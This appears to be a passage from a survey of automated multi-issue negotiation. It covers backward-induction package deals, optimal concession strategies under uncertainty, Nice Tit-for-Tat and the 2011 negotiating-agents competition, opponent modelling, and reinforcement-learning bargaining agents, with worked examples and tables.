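In the experiments so far, researchers chose the agents' concession rules and measured the results, whereas bargaining theory is used to derive the offers an agent should make, given what it knows. Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2006), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, begin with agents that know each other's preferences. These agents settle in the first round and lose nothing by doing so. Baarslag, Hadfi and colleagues, in *Optimal Non-adaptive Concession Strategies with Incomplete Information*, study an agent that knows only how likely its counterpart is to accept each demand, and find that it does best by starting high and conceding gradually.

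### Agreement in the first round

Fatima and colleagues treat each issue as a pie of size 1 that shrinks by a factor δ every period. The agents take turns making offers, and both get nothing if they haven't agreed by the deadline. Each agent knows the deadline, δ and the weight the other gives each issue.

In the simplest case, two agents divide a single pie. If there is only one period, the first agent demands the whole pie, and the second accepts because it would get nothing by refusing. If there are two periods, the second agent could wait and take the whole pie in period 2, when it will have shrunk to δ. The first agent therefore offers the second agent δ immediately and keeps 1 − δ. Reasoning from the last period back to the first is called backward induction, and it works for any deadline.

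In the package-deal procedure, every offer covers all the issues, and the counterpart accepts or rejects it as a whole. Backward induction determines how much utility the counterpart must get. Many packages would provide that much, so the proposer looks for the one that leaves the proposer with the most utility. For each issue, the proposer divides its own weight by the counterpart's to find how much utility it loses for each unit the counterpart gains. It concedes the issue with the lowest ratio first, then the next lowest, until the counterpart has the required utility.

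In the earlier two-issue example, the buyer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the seller's are 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose there are two periods, δ is 0.5, and the buyer makes the first offer.

1. In period 2, the seller would take both pies at half their size, worth 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5 to it.
2. In period 1, the buyer must therefore offer the seller 0.5.
3. The buyer's ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the first issue and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the second, so it gives away the second issue first.
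4. Five-eighths of the second issue is worth 0.5 to the seller. The buyer keeps the rest of it and all of the first issue, worth 0.875.

The seller accepts at once, before delay can reduce the value being divided. Fatima and colleagues prove that agreement is immediate and Pareto efficient for any number of issues and any deadline. These agents lose nothing by agreeing quickly, because they have worked out the best package before anyone makes an offer.

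The largest possible surplus in this example is 1.6. How close the agents come to it depends on δ.

| δ | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

All four deals are immediate, and all are Pareto efficient if the agents can trade only these two issues. When δ is higher, the seller loses less by waiting for its turn, so the buyer has to offer more. When δ is above 0.8, the buyer must give up part of the issue it values most, and the total falls. With δ at 0.9, adding a third pie of money worth 1 to each side would prevent this drop, because the buyer would hand over the money before any of the first issue.

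The order of offers also matters. In an example by Fatima and colleagues, one agent has weights of 1 and 2, the other has 2 and 1, and δ is again 0.5. Whichever agent proposes first gets 2.25 and the other gets 1.5.

### Settling the issues separately

The agents could also bargain over each issue separately, either simultaneously or one after the other. In the two-issue example, they then split each pie in half. The next table assumes that in the sequential procedure the agents start with the first issue, and that they have two periods for each issue.

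| Procedure | Buyer | Seller | Total | Last agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package deal | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.375 | Period 1 |
| Separate, simultaneous | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Period 1 |
| Separate, sequential | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.75 | Period 2 |

The simultaneous procedure is as fast as the package deal but loses 0.375, because the agents can't trade one issue for the other. The sequential procedure has the same problem, and the second pie also shrinks while the agents settle the first.

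In an example from Fatima and colleagues, one agent weights three issues 1, 2 and 3, and the other weights them 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If the agents bargain over the first two issues together and the third separately, the first agent gets 3.75. If they bargain over all three as one package, it gets 5.125. The other agent gets 0.875 either way. Both deals come in the first period, so the speed of agreement doesn't explain the difference. Agents that follow the 1998 rules on several issues are limited in a similar way, because they move each issue along its own curve.

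### When the weights are uncertain

Fatima and colleagues then let each agent be one of r types, where every type has its own set of weights. An agent knows its own type and how likely each type of counterpart is, and it aims its offer at the type that gives it the highest expected utility.

In their example, δ is 0.5, there are two periods and the proposer has weights of 1 and 2. Its counterpart has a 90% chance of having weights of 5 and 1, and otherwise has the same weights as the proposer. The proposer has two sensible offers. It can ask for three-quarters of the second issue and none of the first, which both types would accept, or for all of the second issue and two-fifths of the first, which only the likelier type would accept. Fatima and colleagues don't calculate the surplus column, which assumes that both sides' points convert to money at the same rate.

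| Offer | Chance of agreement in period 1 | Proposer's expected utility | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 100% | 1.5 | 6.375 |
| Tough | 90% | 2.16 | 5.01 |

The proposer makes the tough offer. The counterpart refuses one time in ten, and the agents then divide pies half the size in period 2. This delay accounts for about a tenth of the lost surplus. Most of the loss occurs when the counterpart accepts, because the proposer then keeps part of an issue that is worth five times as much to the counterpart.

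More generally, with r types, the agents agree by period 2r − 1 or by the deadline, whichever comes first, because every refusal rules out one type and each agent makes an offer only every other period. That means at most three periods with two types and at most 19 with ten. The limit is the same if one agent already knows the other's weights. Fatima and colleagues also prove that the offer in every period is Pareto efficient in terms of expected utility, but the proof leaves out what the agents lose while the pies shrink.

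Even this version leaves out most of the search for unknown preferences. The agents only have to learn which item on a known list describes the counterpart, while the bundle shop had no such list. The calculation also relies on linear utilities. Fatima and colleagues point out that with nonlinear utilities, agents would have to approximate the best package, and the deal might not be Pareto efficient. Because agents in the model can calculate the best package immediately, it can't show how much they would lose by agreeing before they found it.

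### Offers that the counterpart may refuse

Baarslag, Hadfi and their co-authors assume that an agent has a fixed number of offers and ignores the counterpart's offers. In their main case, the two sides divide one pie. The counterpart accepts any share above its reservation value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A demand of x therefore has a 1 − x chance of being accepted.

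With one offer, the agent's expected gain is x(1 − x), which is highest at a demand of 0.5. The agent then closes a deal 50% of the time and gains 0.25 on average. If it has more offers left, a refusal costs it less, so it can demand more. Let Uⱼ be the expected value of having j offers left. With one more offer, the value is

Uⱼ₊₁ = max over x of [x(1 − x) + x × Uⱼ]

The first term is the gain if the counterpart accepts, and the second is the value of continuing if it refuses. The best demand is (1 + Uⱼ)/2, and Uⱼ₊₁ is the square of that demand. The last column of the table below shows the chance of a deal, assuming that acceptance in each round doesn't depend on earlier rounds.

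| Offers left | Next demand | Expected value | Chance of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.39 | 68.75% |
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.48 | 78% |
| 5 | 0.775 | 0.60 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.861 | 0.74 | 95% |

An agent that can make two offers demands 0.625 and then 0.5. With more offers, it demands more and closes more deals, so the usual trade-off between the two seems to disappear.

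This expected value is too high if the agent makes every offer to the same counterpart. Baarslag and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates it because the agent learns nothing from refusals. The error is large. A counterpart with a fixed limit that refuses 0.5 would also have refused 0.625, so the two offers close only 50% of deals and have an expected value of 0.30. The agent would do better to demand two-thirds and then one-third, which closes 67% of deals and has an expected value of 0.33.

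If the counterpart's limit is fixed, the best plan for n offers is to concede in equal steps, which is a linear rule. Its expected value is n/(2(n + 1)), always less than 0.5, whereas the recursion gives 0.96 for 100 offers. The recursion's plan never goes below 0.5, so against a counterpart with a fixed limit it would miss half of all deals, however many offers it had.

Baarslag and colleagues nevertheless found that their agent outperformed every other bidding strategy they tried, including the top three agents from a 2012 competition, in negotiations of 1 to 100 rounds. Its lead was largest with a single round, when many others demanded too much and got no deal. With many rounds, it behaved like an extreme Boulware agent. The other strategies didn't include a linear rule, and some counterparts lowered their demands over time, so the experiment doesn't show which strategy is best against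 a counterpart with a fixed limit.

### Delay costs and outside options

An agent should concede sooner when it has more to lose from a refusal, and hold out longer when it has a good alternative to a deal. The table shows the same calculation for several cases, again with independent rounds.

| Situation | Demands | Chance of a deal | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
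| One offer, outside option worth 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Two offers | 0.625, then 0.5 | 68.75% | 0.39 |
| Two offers, continuing costs 0.1 | 0.575, then 0.5 | 71.25% | 0.33 |
| Two offers, 40% break-off risk after a refusal | 0.575, then 0.5 | 59.75% | 0.33 |
| Two offers, outside option worth 0.2 | 0.68, then 0.6 | 59.2% | 0.46 |

If continuing reduces the agent's utility by 0.1, the second round is worth 0.15 instead of 0.25, so the agent opens with a lower demand and closes slightly more deals. A 40% risk of break-off lowers the second round's value by the same amount and leads to the same demands, but the agent closes fewer deals because some talks end before the second round. Delay and break-off risk can therefore reduce the agent's expected utility equally but produce different deal rates.

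The effect of a delay cost also depends on when the agent incurs it. In *Optimal Negotiation Decision Functions in Time-Sensitive Domains*, Baarslag, Gerding and colleagues charge the agent for each offer it plans to make, even if the counterpart accepts the first. In the example, planning a second offer raises the expected value by 0.14. If the second offer adds a charge of 0.1, the agent still plans both offers, demanding 0.625 and then 0.5. If it adds more than 0.14, the agent makes a single offer, demanding 0.5. The charge changes the opening demand only when it is high enough to eliminate an offer.

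### Choosing packages as well as demands

Baarslag, Gerding and their co-authors also prove that an agent should make its planned offers in order of its own utility, from highest to lowest, whatever the acceptance probabilities. If a less valuable offer came before a more valuable one, the agent would do better by swapping them whenever the counterpart was willing to accept either. Conceding over time is therefore optimal even if the counterpart never reciprocates, as long as each offer's acceptance probability stays the same over time and doesn't depend on earlier refusals.

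To choose which offers to include, one algorithm starts with the package that has the highest expected value on its own. It then keeps adding whichever package most raises the expected value of the whole plan, and stops when the next one would cost more than it adds. This finds the best plan if each extra offer costs at least as much as the one before. A greedy algorithm introduced in 2024 for agents with private reservation values takes time proportional to n²D for n packages and D rounds.

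To apply the method to several issues, Baarslag, Gerding and their co-authors assume that the counterpart accepts a package with a probability equal to its utility for the counterpart. Under this assumption, whenever the algorithm selects a package, it also selects every package that both sides prefer to it. In one scenario, a bicycle maker and a parts supplier bargain over 180 packages. The ninth package the algorithm selects for the supplier is only the supplier's 47th favourite, but its utility for the bicycle maker is 0.78, so it has a good chance of being accepted. An agent that cares only about its own gain therefore has a reason to look for packages its counterpart likes.

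In tests with 15 rounds, the algorithm's agent scored 0.95 on average in a scenario with 1,600 packages, while four other agents scored between 0.85 and 0.89. In a scenario with 27 packages, it scored 0.88 and one other agent matched it. Only the algorithm's agent made full use of the true acceptance probabilities, so the tests show how much this information helps an agent that already has it. *Optimal time-based strategy for automated negotiation*, a follow-up to the algorithm, describes the general problem of bargaining with an unknown opponent as still open.

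### More than one counterpart

An agent's outside option is often another negotiation. Suppose the agent in the one-pie example makes the same demand of two counterparts at once and needs only one deal. Its best demand is 0.577, which succeeds 67% of the time. This yields 0.385 on average, slightly less than making two offers in succession. With a second counterpart, the agent can demand more and still close a deal more often than it would with one counterpart and one offer.

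Xu and Zhu (2026), in *Parallelism or Concession?*, analyse this effect for a buyer that has already sold an item to a customer and must now buy it from one of several sellers. Each extra negotiation has a cost, as does each acceptance beyond the one the buyer needs. Under certain assumptions about the sellers' prices, they prove that a buyer running more negotiations at once should never offer a higher price in each than it would if it ran fewer.

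In the main example, 20 sellers have minimum prices that average 1. A buyer that negotiates with only one seller should offer up to about 1.04, which succeeds 54% of the time. The buyer does best by negotiating with 13 sellers and offering each no more than 0.648. Each seller has only a 16% chance of accepting, but the buyer gets the item 90% of the time. In a market with more varied prices, the best plan earns 0.519, while a buyer that always offers the average price earns 0.269 despite filling slightly more orders.

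These gains depend on the sellers' limits being independent. When Xu and Zhu made the limits strongly correlated, the profit from the same plan fell from 0.519 to 0.042. A planner that accounted for the correlation negotiated with only four sellers, offered each a higher price and earned 0.169. Repeated offers to one counterpart with a fixed limit are an extreme case of the same problem, because one refusal makes the next more likely.

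The outcome of one negotiation can also change the value of another. *A survey on one-to-many negotiation* (Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag, 2025) classifies negotiations by how their outcomes interact. In an example from the *Automated Negotiation League 2025*, Claire wants to arrange dinners with two friends on separate evenings. Tuesday is her favourite single evening, worth 0.7, but adding a second evening to it lowers her utility to 0.3. Monday and Wednesday together are worth 0.9. If she holds out for Tuesday with the first friend and gets it, she can no longer have her best overall plan.

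### Reactions and joint surplus

In the recursion, the counterpart is equally likely to accept a final demand of 0.5 whether the agent opened at 0.95 or 0.625. A counterpart might instead respond to concessions, accepting a second demand of x with probability 1 − x plus the size of the concession the agent just made. The agent should then open by demanding the whole pie, which the counterpart is certain to refuse, and drop to 0.5, which it is certain to accept. The agent gains 0.5 instead of 0.39 because opening high lets it make a larger concession.

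Some newer agents update their estimates during the talks. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes one that estimates the counterpart's current limit as its last offer plus a fixed margin, then weighs the chance of acceptance against the value of continuing. Another version fits a straight line to all the counterpart's offers and extends it by one round. That forecast depends only on the round number, so it still doesn't show how the counterpart would respond to a larger or smaller concession.

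The recursion also maximises only the agent's own gain. With one offer and no outside option, the agent's best demand of 0.5 misses half of the possible deals. The missed deals have the smallest surplus because the counterpart's reservation value is high, so the agent still realises 75% of the available surplus on average. With an outside option worth 0.2, the deal rate falls to 40%, but a deal is worth making only 80% of the time, so the agent again closes half of the worthwhile deals and realises 75% of the surplus. A better outside option can therefore lower the deal rate without losing a larger share of the gains from trade.

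Having time for more offers reduces the loss. Against a counterpart with a fixed limit, an agent that concedes in equal steps and has no outside option realises 89% of the surplus with two offers and 99% with ten, if delay carries no penalty. As in the negotiations over price alone, only missed deals waste surplus here.

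## Agents that estimate the other side's preferences or learn from play

The agents in these models know the counterpart's preferences, or at least how likely the counterpart is to accept each offer. A practical agent has to estimate these from the offers it receives, or learn from practice negotiations which offers succeed. An agent that does this well could find good packages in fewer rounds and lose less surplus when it settles early.

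### Concessions that don't look like concessions

A tit-for-tat agent has to recognise a concession before it can return one. In the earlier two-issue example, the buyer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the seller's are 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose the seller has offered the buyer half of the first issue and none of the second, which is worth 0.9 to the seller and 0.4 to the buyer. The seller now gives up 0.1 of its own utility. Here are three ways it could do so:

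| Buyer's share of the first issue | Buyer's share of the second issue | Seller's loss | Change for the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None | 0.1 | +0.4 |
| One half | One eighth | 0.1 | +0.025 |
| One quarter | Three sixteenths | 0.1 | −0.1625 |

A buyer that matches improvements in its own utility would concede 0.4 in response to the first offer, 0.025 to the second and nothing to the third. The seller gives up as much utility with the third offer as with the first, but it lowers the buyer's utility.

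Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, describe Nice Tit-for-Tat, an agent that reciprocates the counterpart's concessions. They point out that an agent can measure a concession by what the counterpart gave up or by what the agent gained, and can reciprocate in either side's utility, which makes four combinations. They chose to measure and reciprocate in the agent's own utility because it is the only utility function the agent knows for certain. The agent uses its estimate of the counterpart's preferences to decide how much to aim for and to make its own concessions attractive to the counterpart.

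### One round of Nice Tit-for-Tat

After each offer from the counterpart, the agent takes these steps:

1. It updates its estimate of the counterpart's utility function.
2. It uses this estimate to locate the Nash point, the package with the highest product of the two sides' utilities.
3. It measures how far the counterpart's offer has come towards the Nash point, in the agent's own utility.
4. It moves the same share of the way from its own best package towards the Nash point.
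5. Among the packages worth about that much to itself, it proposes the one it expects the counterpart to like best.

An agent can use Bayesian learning to estimate its counterpart's preferences. It starts with many guesses about those preferences and gives more weight to the ones under which the counterpart's offers look like steady concessions. *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (Buron, Guessoum and Ductor, 2019) uses this method and explains that it assumes the counterpart concedes at a roughly constant rate.

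Suppose the buyer considers only two guesses about the seller's weights on two issues, 0.2 and 0.8 or the reverse, and thinks they are equally likely. The seller first demands everything, then offers half of the first issue. This lowers the seller's utility by 0.1 under the first guess and 0.4 under the second. If the buyer expects concessions of about 0.1, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.15, the probability of the first guess rises from 50% to 88%.

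If the buyer estimates the seller's preferences correctly, it finds that the Nash point gives each side its preferred issue and a utility of 0.8. The seller offers 70% of the first issue, which is worth 0.56 to the buyer, or 70% of the buyer's utility at the Nash point. The buyer's best package is worth 1, which is 0.2 more than it gets at the Nash point. The buyer concedes 70% of that difference and demands a package worth 0.86.

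The buyer asks for all of the first issue and 30% of the second, which gives it 0.86 and leaves the seller 0.56. It could make the same concession by asking for 82.5% of the first issue and all of the second, but that would leave the seller only 0.035.

Baarslag and colleagues rejected a simpler version in which the agent gives up as much utility as the counterpart has offered it. In the example, a buyer using this version would be willing to lower its demand from 1 to 0.44, so it would accept the seller's offer of 0.56 at once, although a package worth 0.8 to each side exists. Such an agent would be satisfied with a utility of one half in any scenario.

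An agent that aims for the Nash point bases its demands on its estimate of the other side's preferences. If the buyer wrongly believed that the seller's weights matched its own, it would see every gain for one side as a loss for the other, place the Nash point at 0.5 each, and consider an offer worth 0.56 to itself generous. A poor estimate can therefore make the agent concede too much as well as choose inefficient packages.

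### When both agents wait

Two tit-for-tat agents can easily get stuck. If both open with their own best package and neither concedes, neither has a concession to match. The 1998 agents avoided this by starting with a time-dependent rule.

Two Nice Tit-for-Tat agents can stall before reaching the Nash point they both aim for, even with perfect estimates. Suppose the buyer and the seller have each come 70% of the way. Each receives an offer worth 0.56, calculates that the other has come 70% of the way, and stays where it is. The same happens at any other point short of 100%, including 0%, because each agent only matches progress that the other has already made.

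The agent therefore needs another reason to concede. According to Baarslag and colleagues, it cooperates at first, and *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* adds that it concedes more when time is running out, there are many possible packages or the discount factor is high. It also ignores an offer that is worse than the last one instead of retaliating. This rule prevents a misread concession from setting off a series of reprisals, but can't start a concession by itself.

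Waiting until time is short can make a deal worth much less. In one of the scenarios used in 2011, a deal has lost 35% of its value by halfway to the deadline and 58% by the deadline.

### The 2011 competition

Nice Tit-for-Tat competed in the second annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition in 2011. Eighteen teams entered and eight reached the final, where their agents negotiated in pairs over eight scenarios with between 3 and 390,625 possible packages. The agents had three minutes per negotiation and had no information about their counterpart's preferences or strategy. A failed negotiation scored zero, and in four of the scenarios the value of a deal shrank over time.

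The organisers ranked the agents by their own utility. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* also gives the average scores for every pairing over 30 repetitions of the final, including each agent against a copy of itself. The joint utility in the table is the sum of the two sides' scores.

| Agent | Own utility | Counterparts' utility | Joint utility | Joint utility against a copy of itself |
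|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardHeaded | 0.75 | 0.61 | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Gahboninho | 0.74 | 0.65 | 1.39 | 1.43 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.53 | 1.55 |
| AgentK2 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.38 | 1.42 |
| TheNegotiator | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| BRAMAgent | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| ValueModelAgent | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1.25 | 1.19 |

Nice Tit-for-Tat came seventh, although the differences between fourth and seventh place were not statistically significant. Its joint utility was also unremarkable. It did worse against a copy of itself than it did on average against the other finalists, possibly because two copies wait for each other, though the scores can't confirm this.

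The winner, HardHeaded, also estimated its counterpart's preferences from how often each value appeared in the counterpart's offers, and chose the package that seemed best for the counterpart. But it lowered its demands very slowly. It got the highest utility of any finalist and left its counterparts with the least, and two HardHeaded agents negotiating with each other did worse than two copies of any other agent.

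IAMhaggler2011 had by far the highest joint utility, without modelling its counterpart's preferences. It predicted how fast the counterpart would concede, set its own demand accordingly, and proposed random packages worth about that much to itself. It also conceded more than any other finalist to a counterpart that conceded steadily, and its counterparts received most of the benefit.

This seems to contradict the tariff experiment, where larger concessions wasted more. But the tariff agents always reached a deal and lost nothing by delaying, whereas the competition penalised both failure and delay. (The utilities in the competition are also normalised points, not money, so their sum is only a rough measure of surplus.)

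The pairwise scores don't separate failed negotiations from poor deals, but they put limits on some deal rates. ValueModelAgent never accepted an offer worth less than 0.7 to it. In the largest scenario, where the two sides' interests strongly conflict and delay carries no penalty, its average score was 0.037. If it also never made an offer worth less than 0.7 to itself, it can't have reached a deal in more than about 5% of those negotiations.

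In the smallest scenario, the only possible deals gave the two sides utilities of 1 and 0.16, 0.16 and 1, or 0.3 each. The finalists' average joint utility was 0.82 out of a possible 1.16, so they must have agreed at least 71% of the time. This scenario is also awkward for Nice Tit-for-Tat because it has two Nash points, each very good for one side and very bad for the other. Both of these deals have a utility product of 0.16, while the even deal has a product of 0.09.

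Nice Tit-for-Tat did better in the two scenarios where the average package was furthest from Pareto efficient, coming second of eight in one and third in the other. Knowing the counterpart's preferences should help most in these scenarios. The agent came last in two others that had no discounting, including one where both sides could get close to their maximum.

### Did the agent match its counterparts?

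Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, measured how much agents conceded to a linear conceder and to a hardliner that only ever asked for its best package. Their concession rate is

(1 − m) / (1 − f)

where m is the lowest utility the agent demanded at any point, and f is what it would get from the counterpart's best package. A rate of 0 means that it never conceded, and 1 means that it gave in completely. The first row below comes from that experiment, which used two scenarios. The others come from a repeat with the eight scenarios of the 2011 final.

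| Agent | Rate against a linear conceder | Rate against a hardliner |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Nice Tit-for-Tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Nice Tit-for-Tat, as entered in 2011 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| HardHeaded | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| IAMhaggler2011 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Boulware | 0.16 | 1.00 |

The simple version conceded to the conceder and held firm against the hardliner. Baarslag and colleagues call such an agent a matcher, and found no others. In their 2013 description of Nice Tit-for-Tat, they cite this analysis as showing that their entrant was the only agent in the tournament to match its counterpart's behaviour. But the version they entered conceded far more to the hardliner than to the conceder, and its concession rates against the two are close to those of a Boulware agent.

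The low rate against the conceder is consistent with matching, because an agent that aims for the Nash point has less to concede. In the two-issue example, a buyer that goes all the way from 1 to 0.8 has a concession rate of only 0.2. The high rate against the hardliner is harder to reconcile with tit-for-tat. It probably comes from the extra concessions the agent makes when time is short, since the measure records the agent's lowest demand but not when the agent made it.

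Against the linear conceder, agents that conceded less scored higher, and differences in concession rate accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. The relationship was weak and reversed against the hardliner, where agents that conceded more tended to score higher.

Baarslag and colleagues suggest that tit-for-tat doesn't win tournaments because it fails to exploit counterparts that concede, and the scores by counterpart support this. Nice Tit-for-Tat earned 0.72 against Gahboninho, the most of any finalist, and 0.64 against HardHeaded, second only to TheNegotiator. Against each of the other five counterparts, it ranked fifth or sixth of seven agents. For example, it earned 0.84 against IAMhaggler2011, while HardHeaded and Gahboninho each earned 0.91.

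A tournament of different entrants therefore undervalues it. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* examines which finalist a player would switch to if it knew what the other player was using. The best reply to Gahboninho is Nice Tit-for-Tat, the best reply to Nice Tit-for-Tat is AgentK2, and the best reply to AgentK2 is Gahboninho. Repeated switching leads into this cycle from any starting pair. HardHeaded is outside the cycle because it is a good reply to each of the three agents but never the best.

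### Predicting the counterpart's next move

If the best reply depends so much on the counterpart, recognising the counterpart's strategy should help. *A Data-Driven Method for Recognizing Automated Negotiation Strategies* (2021) trains a classifier on bid sequences from past negotiations, so that an agent can identify its counterpart's strategy from the bids so far and adapt. The test pool contains eight finalists from the competition and two basic strategies.

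Based on the 2011 scores, an agent that identified each of the eight finalists before its first offer, and always used the best reply from among the eight strategies, would score 0.758 on average, compared with 0.736 for Gahboninho, the best single strategy. Perfect recognition would therefore add only 3%, and a real agent would have to negotiate for a while before it could recognise its counterpart. The gain could be larger if the agent could design a new reply to each counterpart instead of choosing from the eight strategies.

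Other agents predict the counterpart's offers directly. *Practical Strategies for Agent-Based Negotiation in Complex Environments* (Williams, 2012) presents the approach behind IAMhaggler2011, which uses Gaussian process regression to fit a curve to the counterpart's past offers and estimate how uncertain the forecast is. The agent predicts when the counterpart's offers will be worth most after discounting and sets its own pace of concession accordingly. In scenarios with heavy discounting, where delay greatly reduces a deal's value, Williams's most advanced agent scored 2.3% more than the next best agent.

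Buron and colleagues use the same kind of forecast in negotiations with no known deadline. They apply it to factoring, in which a small company sells its unpaid invoices to a funder at a discount. Either side may lose interest at any moment, for example because the customer has paid the invoice, so an agent can't fit a concession curve to the time remaining.

Their agent borrows a technique from programs that play Go. It simulates many ways the negotiation could continue, using its estimates of the counterpart's preferences and future bids, and favours the offers that led to good results. In their tests, neither a tit-for-tat agent nor Nice Tit-for-Tat beat it. The tests compared how well each side did, so they don't show whether the deals had more surplus.

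### Learning when to accept

Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that starts without a model of its counterpart. One neural network decides whether to accept an offer and another decides what to propose. Training adjusts both after each practice negotiation so that choices that led to high rewards become more likely. The reward is the agent's own utility, or −1 if there is no deal within 20 rounds.

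Many of the counterparts follow time-dependent rules, and Chang first works out the best moment to accept an offer from one of them. If the two sides divide a single pie and its value shrinks by a factor d each round, an offer in round t is worth

(t/20)^(1/β) × dᵗ

to the agent, where β is the same parameter as in the 1998 formulas. This is highest in round −1/(β ln d), or at the deadline if that comes first. The table applies the formula with d = 0.95, treating rounds as continuous.

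| Counterpart's β | Best round to accept | Value left to divide | Agent gets | Counterpart gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Boulware) | 20 | 36% | 36% | 0% |
| 1 (linear) | 19.5 | 37% | 36% | 1% |
| 2 | 9.7 | 61% | 42% | 18% |
| 5 | 3.9 | 82% | 59% | 23% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 90% | 72% | 19% |

A counterpart that concedes faster ends the talks sooner, so less value is lost to delay. It also gets more for itself than a Boulware counterpart, which ends up with nothing because the agent predicts that it will give up everything at the deadline and waits. Holding out works only against an agent that can't predict the final concession or would lose too much by waiting for it.

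The trained agent learned part of this. When it made the offers and delay carried no penalty, talks lasted 16.9 rounds on average against a Boulware counterpart (β = 0.3) and 15.1 against a linear one. Its payoff stayed at around 84% of the maximum. It settled somewhat early because waiting one round too long would have left it with no deal.

When the agent only had to decide whether to accept, its timing was least accurate against a nearly linear counterpart, where timing mattered least. It missed the best round by 11.6 rounds on average. With β = 3, it missed by only 5 rounds but lost almost twice as much utility, because the value of accepting falls more steeply on either side of the best round.

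### Better packages, longer talks

Chang also compared two ways for a linear counterpart to pick a package once its rule has set the utility to demand. One is to pick a random package with that utility. The other is to concede first on the issue it values least, then on the one it values next least. The three issues are worth 1, 2 and 3 to the learning agent and 3, 2 and 1 to the counterpart. The value of a deal shrinks by 6% per round, and the figures are averages over 400 negotiations.

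| Counterpart's packages | Distance from the Pareto frontier | Learning agent's payoff | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random at the required utility | 0.54 | 1.84 | 4.89 |
| Least valued issue first | 0.00 | 2.61 | 5.70 |

The Pareto frontier is the set of all Pareto-efficient deals, so a distance of zero means that the second counterpart wasted nothing. Both versions of the counterpart concede at the same pace, but the learning agent earned 42% more with the second and negotiated for longer. Chang attributes the longer talks to the better offers, so the extra rounds did not make the deals efficient.

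We can estimate joint utility from the averages. With random packages, talks average 4.89 rounds, by which point a linear counterpart demands about 4.5 of its 6 points, and the total before discounting is about 7.0. With the least valued issue first, talks average 5.7 rounds, the counterpart demands about 4.3 points, and the total is about 8.0, the maximum. If delay reduces both sides' utility equally, the totals fall to about 5.2 and 5.6, so the longer talks cancel only part of the gain from better packages.

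Conceding the least valued issue first works in this experiment because the two sides rank the issues in opposite orders, but it isn't always efficient. Suppose the learning agent's weights were instead 3, 2.9 and 0.1. If the counterpart gave away the third issue, it would lose 1 point and the agent would gain 0.1. If it gave away half of the second issue, it would also lose 1 point, but the agent would gain 1.45. To find the better concession, the counterpart has to compare both sides' weights, as Fatima and colleagues' agents do, so it must know or estimate the agent's preferences. Chang acknowledges that the study covers only one ordering of preferences.

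The learning agent's offers show that trial and error can partly replace such an estimate. The agent varied its demand most on the issue the counterpart valued most, where a small concession did most to win acceptance. Its results also depended on how it drew its offers. Against a linear counterpart, it earned 4.99 points in 11.0 rounds with a normal distribution, and its deals were 0.08 from the frontier. With a Cauchy distribution, which produces more extreme offers, it earned 5.05 points and would rank higher in a tournament, but its deals took longer (14.7 rounds) and were less efficient (0.22 from the frontier).

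### Practice against tit-for-tat

Chang then trained the agent against two kinds of tit-for-tat. The first copied the learning agent's percentage changes on each issue, as in 1998. It tended to concede on the issue it valued most, so its offers moved away from the frontier. The learning agent exploited this and moved towards a package worth 5 to itself and 3 to the tit-for-tat agent.

The second followed the idea of Nice Tit-for-Tat. It estimated the agent's weights from the average of the agent's past offers and, at each level of demand, chose the package that seemed best for the agent. With discounting, the two sides learned to settle near the Nash point, worth 4 to each, in only four moves. They wasted almost nothing, but learning to do this took more than a thousand rounds of training against the same counterpart with the same preferences.

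Training can also teach an agent to refuse deals that would benefit it. When Chang trained two networks against each other, the one making offers kept most of the value at first. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the other began to let some negotiations fail, which gave both sides −1. Refusing a poor but positive offer at the deadline makes an agent worse off in that negotiation, but over many practice negotiations the failures led the first network to share more equally.
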